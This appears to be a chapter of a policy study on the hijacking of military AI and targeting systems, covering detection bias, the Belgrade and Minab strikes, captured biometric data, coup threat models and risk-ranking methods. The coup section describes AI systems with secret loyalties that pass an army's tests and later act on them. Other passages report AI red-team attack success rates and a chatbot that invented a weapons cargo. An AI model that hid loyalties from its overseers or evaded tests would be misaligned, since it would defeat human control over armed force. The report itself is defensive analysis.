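An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then discloses it. The expected number of recorded cases of any kind is therefore

actual cases × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Suppose there were 100 quiet thefts and ten diverted drones (these numbers are invented). If owners detected 20% of the thefts and a quarter of those detections were disclosed, the public would learn of five thefts. If nine of the drones crashed where people could see them, the public would learn of nine diversions. Diversion would look almost twice as common as theft, though it was a tenth as common.

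Several of the discoveries owed a lot to luck. American troops captured a laptop and learned from it that fighters were watching their drone video. Air Force staff found the Cloud One intruders during an upgrade. In 2016 news organisations revealed that British and American intelligence had for years used a listening post in Cyprus to intercept video from Israeli aircraft. The public learned of it only because Edward Snowden had leaked the documents. Even a crashed drone can go unnoticed for a while. Estonians found wreckage near Aakre in August 2026, and the authorities don't know when that drone arrived. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so Herem's count of 39 may be too low.

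Statistics from system owners have the same weakness. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders wrote that they had a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in. A defender can calculate such a rate only from the attempts it knows about, so an undetected break-in does not lower it.

Selective disclosure also distorts the record. Armed forces seldom publish their failures, partly because an admission would tell the attacker what had been discovered. Attackers publicise some successes and hide others. Iran showed a captured drone on television, but an intelligence service that was reading an enemy's targeting system would keep it secret.

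A hijacked AI model would probably be harder to detect than any of these, because its errors can look like ordinary ones and many armed forces may not keep the logs and clean copies needed to tell them apart. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. It is better evidence against frequent or careless takeovers, because leaks, defectors or captured computers would probably have exposed at least one.

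## Evidence on harm to civilians

There is no public case of anyone hijacking a military AI system and using it against civilians. Nobody has shown that Russia chose where the diverted drones in the Baltic states came down.

The evidence is therefore indirect, and it bears on three ways an attack of this kind could happen. An attacker could get false target data past the people who approve strikes, use stolen data to find particular people, or seize control of a force from the inside and use it against its own population. On the first, armed forces have bombed civilians because of wrong data with no attacker involved. On the second, there is some evidence that fighters have used captured records to hunt people. The case for the third rests almost entirely on argument.

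### Strikes on the wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them. The CIA had proposed the target after mistaking the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

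That July, CIA Director George Tenet explained to Congress what had gone wrong. An officer had estimated the headquarters' position from its street address, using a method too rough for aiming bombs. The databases of protected sites still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Later reviewers caught neither mistake because they mostly relied on the same databases. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and phoned colleagues, but the target stayed on the list.

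The closest modern parallel is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It destroyed the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door, and American databases still listed it as a military site.

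The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they were still secret on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what some of them told Bloomberg, and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports what others told CNN. The table combines these accounts with the Associated Press's.

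| Safeguard | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Target database | It listed the site as a Guard facility, though walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017 |
| Analysts' notes | One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main database |
| No-strike list | Staff knew that it was out of date, and cuts to their office had stopped the work of updating it |
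| Warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" |
| Maven | Some users expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, but it recommended the site as a first-day target |
| Civilian-harm team | Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before launch |

Any one of these safeguards might have saved the school, which had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

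Officials have disagreed about how much of this was the fault of AI. In March some told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more probable one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later put some of the blame on excessive trust in Maven. These accounts can be reconciled, because people had left the wrong entry in the database and Maven then helped other people act on it in minutes instead of hours. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. It has since added features that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and Torpey reports that these have already caught some anomalies.

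No account of either strike mentions an intruder. At Minab, old satellite images show the base before the school was walled off from it, which supports the explanation that the strike was a mistake.

A saboteur who planted a false target record would have faced much the same safeguards. Minab is evidence that all of them can fail on the same day against an error that nobody was trying to hide. Belgrade and Minab don't show that sabotage is easy, because the public hears about strikes in which every check failed but never about the wrong targets that a reviewer removed.

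Both errors also had some basis in fact. An arms agency stood near the embassy, and the school had been part of a base. A false record about a hospital with no military past would contradict years of imagery, other databases and the memory of analysts who know the city. The saboteur also wouldn't control whether or when commanders picked the target.

Rapid strikes make sabotage harder to catch. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Analysts prepare many targets well before a war, so this isn't how long they spent on each one, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation. Sabotage is also harder to detect among a large number of targets. If 99.9% of the 13,000 targets struck in the war's early weeks had been correct, 13 would still have been wrong, and an investigator who found a planted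 record among them would probably take it for another outdated one.

A log of who created each record, who last confirmed it and on what evidence would help with both problems, as would proper reviews after strikes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. Cohen reports that by early July, more than four months after the Minab strike, the military had not ordered the usual full review of the intelligence. One official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. If so, the military may eventually learn just as much, but crews were still striking Iran in the meantime, and only a handful of officers were allowed to see what the investigators had learned.

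### Finding people with stolen records

An attacker can get civilians killed without commanding a weapon, since a list of names and addresses may be enough for someone who already has gunmen.

When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they captured some of the handheld scanners that American troops had used to record Afghans' irises, fingerprints and faces. The American database behind the scanners held records on at least 2.5 million people in the country. In March 2022, Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* drew on interviews with 12 Afghans who knew the country's biometric systems, along with foreign researchers, UN staff and two American officers. The officers said each scanner could hold at least several thousand profiles in its own memory, and that these could show which American agency a person had worked for.

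The best evidence is the account of a former Afghan military commander. The Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned his irises and fingerprints with a device he recognised from his own training. They told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they let him go.

His story is good evidence of how the Taliban wanted to use the scanners and that at least one scanner worked. It is also some evidence that they couldn't search everything, since a former commander was probably in at least one of the national systems. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* notes the same uncertainty. Biometric Update also reported that an American special operations veteran had earlier said the Taliban might need outside help, perhaps from Pakistan, to use the devices.

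Other accounts are harder to assess. A judge who had fled her home said that Taliban members then went to her mother's house, and that only the Supreme Court's payroll system linked her to that address. But a neighbour or relative could have given them the address. Sources disagree about whether the Taliban had access to the payroll system for soldiers and police. A former official said they did, while a former government adviser had heard that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell and that the staff believed the Americans had removed the servers.

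Human Rights Watch separately documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first two and a half months of Taliban rule. Nobody has established how many of them, if any, the Taliban found through biometric records. Taliban fighters at checkpoints also used lists of names and photographs, which they could check without a scanner.

Some Afghans had anticipated this danger. One deputy commander had registered for his national identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges interviewed had also hidden their profession. These false entries made the records less useful to anyone who captured them, a protection that the governments and companies behind the systems had not designed. A force that wants to protect people should collect less data about them and be able to erase what it has collected before a city falls.

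Hacked cameras can show where people are now, which old records can't. In November 2025, AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* described how states use hacking to support physical attacks, a practice Amazon calls "cyber-enabled kinetic targeting". In one case, according to SecurityWeek, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry gained access on 17 June 2025 to a compromised server carrying live video from street cameras in Jerusalem. Iran launched missiles at the city on 23 June.

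In the other case, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard broke into a ship's tracking system in 2021 and later into cameras on other vessels. *Amazon blames Iran for combining cyber espionage with physical attacks* reports that in January 2024 the group searched for the location of one ship, which came under attack a few days later. The attack, on 1 February, did no damage.

The ship is the stronger case, because the hackers looked for a single vessel out of thousands and somebody then attacked it. The Jerusalem case rests mostly on timing. Iran and Israel were at war that June, so an attack six days after the intrusion was likely even without access to cameras. The Hacker News (2025) does quote Israel's cyber directorate as saying that Iranians had been trying to reach cameras "to understand what happened and where their missiles hit", which could help them aim the next salvo. Amazon's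 security chief told CyberScoop that hacked cameras also let planners adjust their aim while weapons are in flight, but neither case shows that anyone did so.

It is also unclear whether better aim would reduce civilian deaths. A crew that can see where its missiles fall will kill fewer bystanders if it is trying to hit a headquarters, but more people if it is trying to hit a crowd.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the personal data inside commercial AI models creates a similar danger. Developers train these models on text and images about ordinary people, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. Attackers can extract pieces of the training data by querying a model, and no method reliably removes a person's data after training. An enemy could therefore use a commercial model to learn about people and feed the results into surveillance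 or target lists. The paper cites as precedents Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to select targets in Gaza. It recommends keeping personal data out of commercial models and keeping those models out of military systems.

The first two steps have good support, including the extraction experiment on ChatGPT. The step from extracted data to a target list has much weaker support. Extraction yields whatever the model happened to memorise, which may be years old and about the wrong people. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the Israeli systems weren't commercial models of this kind. Someone trying to find a particular person would also usually do better with a data broker, a phone company or a hacked ministry.

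The case that a hijacked military model could harm civilians is more persuasive if the model is used to combine records than if it stores them. One cited project ran faces from smart glasses through a face-search service and had a language model work out each person's name and job from the results. Models are much better at this now than they were in 2024. A captured payroll file is more dangerous when software can match it against photographs, addresses and social media posts in an afternoon. Keeping personal data out of the model's training would do little to prevent such matching.

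### Turning a force on its own population

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers attackers who don't need to break in. It starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

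Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, so a small group would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for the group to gain control of such AI. A head of government or a general could openly deploy systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass the army's tests and later act on those loyalties. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop the insiders.

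They add that the group wouldn't need to control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed in their barracks. If that remains true, a fairly small robotic force would be enough for a coup, as long as the rest of the army hesitated.

A coup need not kill many people, and its leaders would usually prefer that it didn't. But a government that holds power through machines can order them to fire on a crowd without relying on soldiers who might refuse. Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went ahead under other commanders.

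The most obvious objection is that there aren't enough machines. Maven and GenAI.mil help people do staff work, but neither can control a street. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to build safeguards. But they weren't replying to Davidson and colleagues, and they explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. The Pentagon has been quick to adopt AI for office work and targeting. The more important measure is how quickly it adopts robots that could replace infantry, and there the sceptics have a stronger case for now.

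A second objection is that no sensible army would give one person sole command of a robotic force, or buy it from one supplier without testing it. Davidson and colleagues expect competition with rivals to push armies into deploying systems quickly, and a hidden loyalty may survive the tests. This part of their argument looks stronger than it did in 2025, because audits failed to find secret loyalties by questioning a model. But a loyalty planted in a laboratory model is still weak evidence that a robotic battalion would follow one through months of exercises.

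Their remedies also have drawbacks. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and AI companies to share their best models with more than one outside body, so that no small group has a monopoly. But more suppliers and wider access would also give foreign spies more ways in. They also want rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup. A system that refuses unlawful orders would restore something like soldiers' ability to refuse them, but an armed force may object to a weapon that decides which orders are lawful, as the Pentagon objected to the limits built into Claude.

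A president who has legal command of a force and uses it to cancel an election hasn't hijacked anything in the technical sense, because every login is genuine. It counts as a takeover only if the system belongs to the state and its constitution rather than to the president. Access logs and passwords offer little protection against a president with legal command, which is why Davidson and colleagues strongly emphasize dividing control in advance.

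### Who would want this, and who would want the blame to fall elsewhere

A state at war can kill civilians with its own weapons, so it has little need to hijack an enemy's. Using a hijacked system this way would also mean losing useful access to it, and the state would risk retaliation and prosecution if its role were discovered. Terrorist groups have a clearer motive to kill civilians and face fewer of these restraints, but a truck or a cheap drone will serve them better.

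Getting the enemy blamed is the more plausible motive for a state. Iran's response to the deaths at the school in Minab suggests how useful such blame can be. The Associated Press reports that Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number 168, the official death toll, and that Iran's negotiators named their team after the school. Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' families for propaganda. In November, Iran's ambassador was still using America's military AI as an argument in the UN Security Council.

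States have staged attacks before to put the blame on others. In 1954, Israeli agents planted bombs in American and British cultural centres and other civilian buildings in Egypt, hoping that local groups would be blamed. The plot failed and became a lasting embarrassment for Israel.

Hijacking would make the deception more convincing, because the weapon really would be the enemy's. Iran could discredit the United States by causing an American missile to hit Iranians, but it would be killing its own citizens. An attacker might be more tempted to choose victims in a third country, especially a powerful one. After the bombing in Belgrade, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing has never accepted that the strike was an accident. In a 2026 episode that Torpey mentions, a chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship, and American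 forces came close to boarding it. Nobody planted that error, but it would have suited an attacker who wanted a clash between the two countries.

An enemy that wants the United States to be blamed for civilian deaths can usually just wait, though, because a force that strikes thousands of targets will make real mistakes that propagandists can publicise. The enemy might manufacture a mistake if it couldn't wait, for example in the days before a vote on whether to join a war.

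### Who answers for the strike

Suppose a state's hackers take over another country's armed drone and fire on a market. The law is fairly clear that the hackers are the attackers and that deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, whoever owns the weapon. Their state is also responsible if they belong to its army or intelligence service or are private hackers acting on its instructions. It is harder to say whether a state is responsible for the acts of a criminal gang that it only pays and shelters. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that arming and financing rebels didn't make the United States responsible for their crimes, because it lacked effective control over the operations in which they were committed.

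The drone owner's legal position is different from the hijacker's because nobody in the owner's force decided to attack. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they fail to prevent among their subordinates, but an enemy hacker isn't a subordinate, and setting a careless password is very different from intending to kill. No treaty specifies how well a state must secure its weapons against hackers. The victims' families might be able to sue the state for negligence, most likely under national law, but governments often protect themselves from such claims in wartime.

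The system's owner is more likely to bear some responsibility when an attacker falsifies data. If its soldiers choose to strike a building because an enemy has altered a record, they have still launched the attack, and they have a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The saboteur may be guilty of committing the crime through the soldiers, even if the soldiers are innocent. Their innocence depends on what they could reasonably have known.

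Investigators reached different conclusions about responsibility for the Belgrade and Minab strikes. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for Yugoslavia found that the bomber's crew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had misinformed them. The United States voluntarily paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and later paid $28 million for the embassy. After Minab, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Torpey, the mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already called the use of outdated intelligence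 a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for this crime, and the mission isn't a court. But the mission's reasoning would apply even if an enemy had planted the record, because forgery is a weak defence for a commander who bypassed a warning that the data were old.

A supplier would probably argue, as Palantir does about Minab, that the customer is responsible for the data. That defence is weaker if the attacker got in through a flaw in the supplier's own software or altered the model before delivery. The law of war may not apply to a leader who turns a force on the population, because there may be no war. Human rights law still applies, and a widespread or systematic attack on civilians is a crime against humanity even in peacetime.

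All of this depends on establishing what happened. Investigators can identify a missile's maker from its wreckage, but not the person who chose its coordinates. The Hacker News reports that the hackers in Amazon's cases used commercial privacy services to hide their origin. Other hackers have planted clues that point to somebody else. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces of North Korean code, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

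Even without a hijacker, blame for Minab has been hard to settle in public. According to Cohen, the military's first two reviews indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. Yet President Trump still said in July that there might never be a conclusive report. He also suggested that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated. Iran kept most foreign journalists out of the country.

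A hijacking would add another difficulty, because the force that launched the weapon would have an obvious reason to blame hackers. To prove that hackers were responsible, it would have to show outsiders the logs of a classified system and admit how the intruder got in. During a war, it might well prefer to keep this information secret, even if that meant its claim was not believed.

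## How the scenarios are ranked: likelihood, severity and a worked example

An armed force has to protect its targeting systems even when investigators haven't agreed on who caused a strike. It has no reliable count of past hijackings to help it decide whether to spend more on preventing theft, sabotage or false targets, so analysts rely on estimates. Most of their methods combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, though some deliberately leave likelihood out.

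### Attack trees and risk tables

An *attack tree*, a method that the security researcher Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, has an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. Some steps are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others are all necessary. If the steps are independent and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

P(at least one alternative works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

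P(all the necessary steps work) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an intruder in a headquarters network wants to plant a false target and needs permission to change records. With invented figures, a stolen administrator's account gives a 12% chance of getting that permission and a software flaw gives a 9% chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20%. If the officers who check targets would miss the false one 5% of the time, the attack's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

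Even without numbers, the tree shows that both routes lead through the officers' check, so improving the check helps against both. But any route the analyst didn't think of counts as impossible. The steps may also depend on each other. An intruder with an administrator's account might be able to see what the officers look for and forge it. Multiplying the two chances would then make the attack look less likely than it is.

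Many organisations use a simpler method, the *risk matrix*. It is a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other, and each cell's colour shows the priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that the format itself causes errors. Suppose the "medium" likelihood band runs from 10% to 50%, and the "serious" severity band from 10 to 100 points. The table shows three invented risks.

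| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Cell in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90 | 40.5 | Medium, serious |
| B | 11% | 11 | 1.2 | Medium, serious |
| C | 9% | 95 | 8.6 | Low, serious |

A and B get the same colour, although A is more than 30 times as large as B. C may get a lower priority than B, although C is seven times as large. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. When the more severe risks are less likely, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

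Hijacking scenarios probably follow that pattern. Theft is relatively likely but rarely kills anyone directly, while a strike on civilians would be rarer and far more severe. Using numbers instead of colours avoids Cox's errors, but it requires someone to supply those numbers.

### Starting from the unacceptable outcome

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 2010s, doesn't need probabilities. It extends a safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis to deliberate attacks. Analysts first list the losses that the owner will not accept, then the states of the system that could lead to them. Next they map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller relies on. They then ask how each decision could do harm, whether because the action is harmful in itself, missing when needed,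 badly timed, or too long or too short. Finally, they work out how an accident or an attacker could bring this about.

For a targeting system, one unacceptable loss would be killing civilians in a strike. An officer could cause it by approving a strike on a building with no military use, and might do so because the map, video and written summary all come from the same compromised software. The analysis leads to a requirement that each approval rest on at least one piece of evidence from outside that software. The requirement is the same whether the cause is a spy, a software fault or an old database entry, so analysts don't have to estimate how many spies there are.

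This method is good at finding missing safeguards, but an analysis of a large system can produce hundreds of requirements without showing which to fund first. The results also depend on which losses the owner lists at the start. If the owner lists only lost data and lost availability, the analysts may never look at how a false target reaches an officer.

### Polls, war games and red teams

Experts can estimate missing probabilities, but words such as "likely" are a bad way to collect their estimates. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Banerjee and Aarne's rating of "moderately likely" for insiders and terrorists is ambiguous in the same way.

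Asking for percentages removes that ambiguity. Delphi polls, which RAND developed in the 1950s, also keep the answers anonymous so that a senior officer doesn't sway the others, and let experts revise their answers over several rounds. But the experts may agree because they have all read the same few reports. They also can't learn from their errors as quickly as weather forecasters, who see the result the next day, because they may wait years for a single confirmed case of a hijacked targeting system.

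War games are better at showing how an opponent might react than at measuring how often something will happen, because a game usually produces one sequence of events and a different team might have played it differently. The organisers can also change the result. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and continued under tighter rules. The restart was defensible because they had other things to test, but a reader who saw only the final result would have missed the success of the surprise attack, which was the most useful finding.

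Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, grew out of war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to an early nineteenth-century Prussian game in which red pieces were the enemy and blue pieces were Prussia. They argue that today's AI red teams look for flaws in the model and neglect the people and software around it.

The published literature supports that criticism. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on traditional cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses or breaking into it by ordinary hacking. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. Military teams may do more than they publish, and DARPA's SABER programme plans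 to combine the two skills. But a force that hired one team of each kind could get good reports from both and still not learn whether a stolen password would let someone change a model's output.

A red team's findings also depend on what it was told to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. The instructions ranged in length from a single line to several hundred words, and in scope from finding any bad behaviour to testing one named risk. The researchers then rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable result, and another AI model judged which had succeeded.

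More detailed instructions often made the attacker less successful. Attacks worked 14.6% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, and 12.5% of the time when they named a specific harm. GLM-5.2, the largest target, looked nearly three times as unsafe with the vague instructions, at 13.9% compared with about 5%. The rate was lower with the specific instructions because naming something highly dangerous triggered refusals.

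Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't add or remove examples within a set of instructions, so other differences between the five sets may explain the gap. The four properties they examined (detail, length, examples and definitions of harm) together explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The main patterns held when a frontier model was the attacker or target, but the researchers used no human red teams and attacked no military systems, so their percentages are a poor guide to what people would find in a command network.

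Whatever the percentages are, anyone who uses a red team's report to estimate a probability should first read the team's instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". If a team is told to steal data from a targeting system, its result may not show whether it could have put a hospital on the target list. The main published threat models don't treat killing civilians as an attacker's aim, so a team that takes its instructions from one of them probably won't test for it.

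### A worked example

Imagine a headquarters tool that reads drone video and drafts target proposals, each of which two officers must check before a strike. All the figures in this example are invented. Intruders have a 0.10 chance of breaching the tool in a given year. The example counts only the main result of each breach, and in the remaining 17% of breaches the intruders achieve nothing important. For each outcome,

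expected harm per year = P(breach) × P(outcome after a breach) × severity

Severity is in points, with theft of the tool's data or model set at 10.

| Outcome | Chance after a breach | Chance per year | Severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 | 0.048 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Degradation | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10 | 0.25 |
| False picture for commanders | 0.09 | 0.009 | 30 | 0.27 |
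| Strike on civilians | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The 0.01 in the last row comes from the attack tree above, where a 0.2 chance of write access is multiplied by a 0.05 chance of getting a false target past both checks.

Theft is the most likely outcome, at roughly once in 21 years, while a strike on civilians would happen about once in 1,000 years. But the strike ranks first by expected harm, at twice the figure for theft, because it is 48 times less likely but 100 times as severe. Two analysts who agree on every number in the table could still give a commander different advice if one ranks by likelihood and the other by expected harm.

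The strike's first place depends heavily on how well the officers perform. If the chance of passing both checks is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the strike's expected harm falls to 0.2 and it drops to last place, while a chance of 0.25 raises the expected harm to 5. The strike and theft have equal expected harm at a chance of 0.024, so to know which matters more, a force would have to measure its officers' performance to within a few percentage points. In experiments, people deferred to unreliable AI advice at rates from about 8% to 58%, depending partly on whether they could check the advice.

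The figure of 0.05 also assumes that the two officers work independently. For example, if each alone would let through 22% of false targets, the two together would let through about 5% (0.22²). If the second officer always agrees with the first, the two together will let through 22%, and the strike's expected harm rises to 4.4.

Most intruders who get write access would almost certainly rather keep reading the tool's data than try to cause a strike on civilians, but the example so far assumes that all of them try. If only one in ten does, the strike's original figure of 1.0 falls to 0.1, the lowest of the four. The other rows don't need this correction, because their probabilities already include how likely intruders are to want each outcome.

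| Chance of passing both checks | Strike's expected harm if every intruder with write access tries | If one in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The table covers a 250-fold range, and nobody has good enough evidence to rule out most of it. The intent factor is the hardest number to defend because, although a force can test its officers with planted targets, it has no test for what a foreign intelligence service wants.

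In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) gave one reason to set the factor higher. He warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country because of a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident. An enemy that wants American aircraft out of the region might therefore cause such an incident deliberately. The motive is plausible, but the letter contains no evidence that anyone has such a plan, and Gallego was asking whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility.

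The factor may not stay fixed either. In another 2008 article, on terrorism, Cox criticised the common practice of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were separate quantities. Attackers choose targets partly for their weakness. If intruders learned that the two officers approved nearly everything, more of them might try to plant a target. The chance of passing the checks and the intent factor would then rise together, and better checks could lower both.

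Severity is a moral judgement as much as an estimate. Setting the strike at 1,000 treats it as equal to 100 thefts, and a commander who set it at 400 would put theft first in the original table. Averages also leave out how harm is spread over time. The strike's average of 1.0 points a year means 1,000 points of harm about once in 1,000 years and none in the other years. Some people would reasonably do more to avoid such a disaster than its average suggests, which is a good argument for STPA-Sec's rule against trading unacceptable losses for routine ones.

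Knowing the largest risk doesn't settle what to buy. The next table shows how much expected harm three defences would prevent in a year.

| Defence | Harm prevented if every intruder with write access tries | If one in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the chance of a breach | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Cutting the chance of passing both checks from 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Preventing all theft | 0.48 | 0.48 |

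Halving the chance of a breach is the best defence in both columns because it reduces every kind of harm. If the three defences cost about the same, a force could therefore justify spending on ordinary network security without settling the argument about intent. Better checks appear much less valuable in the second column, but the example counts only hijackings. Officers who look for evidence outside the tool would also catch honest errors, such as the outdated database entry behind the strike on the school in Minab, and those errors don't depend on an attacker's motives.

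### What the rules require

Armed forces aren't entirely free to ignore an unlikely hijacking. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to match their safeguards to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The safeguards include cybersecurity, protection against tampering, and data sources that staff can audit. The services must also design AI in these weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The wording on safeguards mentions consequences but not likelihood, so a programme would have trouble using it to justify weak protection on the grounds that few attackers want to kill civilians.

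The first version of the policy, from November 2012, already listed enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of weapon failures, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

The directive probably doesn't cover the headquarters tool, though. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, and software that only drafts proposals for people to approve is hard to call a weapon. Yet such a tool could send a missile to the wrong building even if the missile itself complied with every rule. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system. The directive would then cover the tool, but a lot of office software would also have to go through a demanding review while the Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster.

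The 2023 wording may also be out of date, so anyone assessing a weapon should check for a newer version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to be reviewed every year after that. Gallego worried that the short deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" would weaken the safeguards, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

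Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a broader requirement. Countries that have joined the protocol must determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified it, but its directive also requires legal reviews when the military services buy or modify autonomous weapons.

These reviews may not cover hijacking. According to the Red Cross's commentary on Article 36, reviewers assess the weapon's normal, expected use and needn't foresee every misuse. A drone that behaves lawfully under its own crew could pass even if its command link is easy to seize. A reviewer could still object in an extreme case. The same protocol bans weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military objective, and if an enemy could easily redirect the drone, its users arguably couldn't direct it reliably.

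The clearest international statement on hacking is one of 11 guiding principles that states adopted in 2019 at UN talks on autonomous weapons. It says states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", along with physical security and the danger of terrorists acquiring them. Another principle calls for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment. Neither principle is binding, and neither includes a method for weighing likelihood against severity, as when comparing a probable theft with a massacre that is unlikely to happen.

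One campaign group counted 98 states that supported a treaty on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. But the review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, had opposed it, and that the rules require consensus among the 128 member states.

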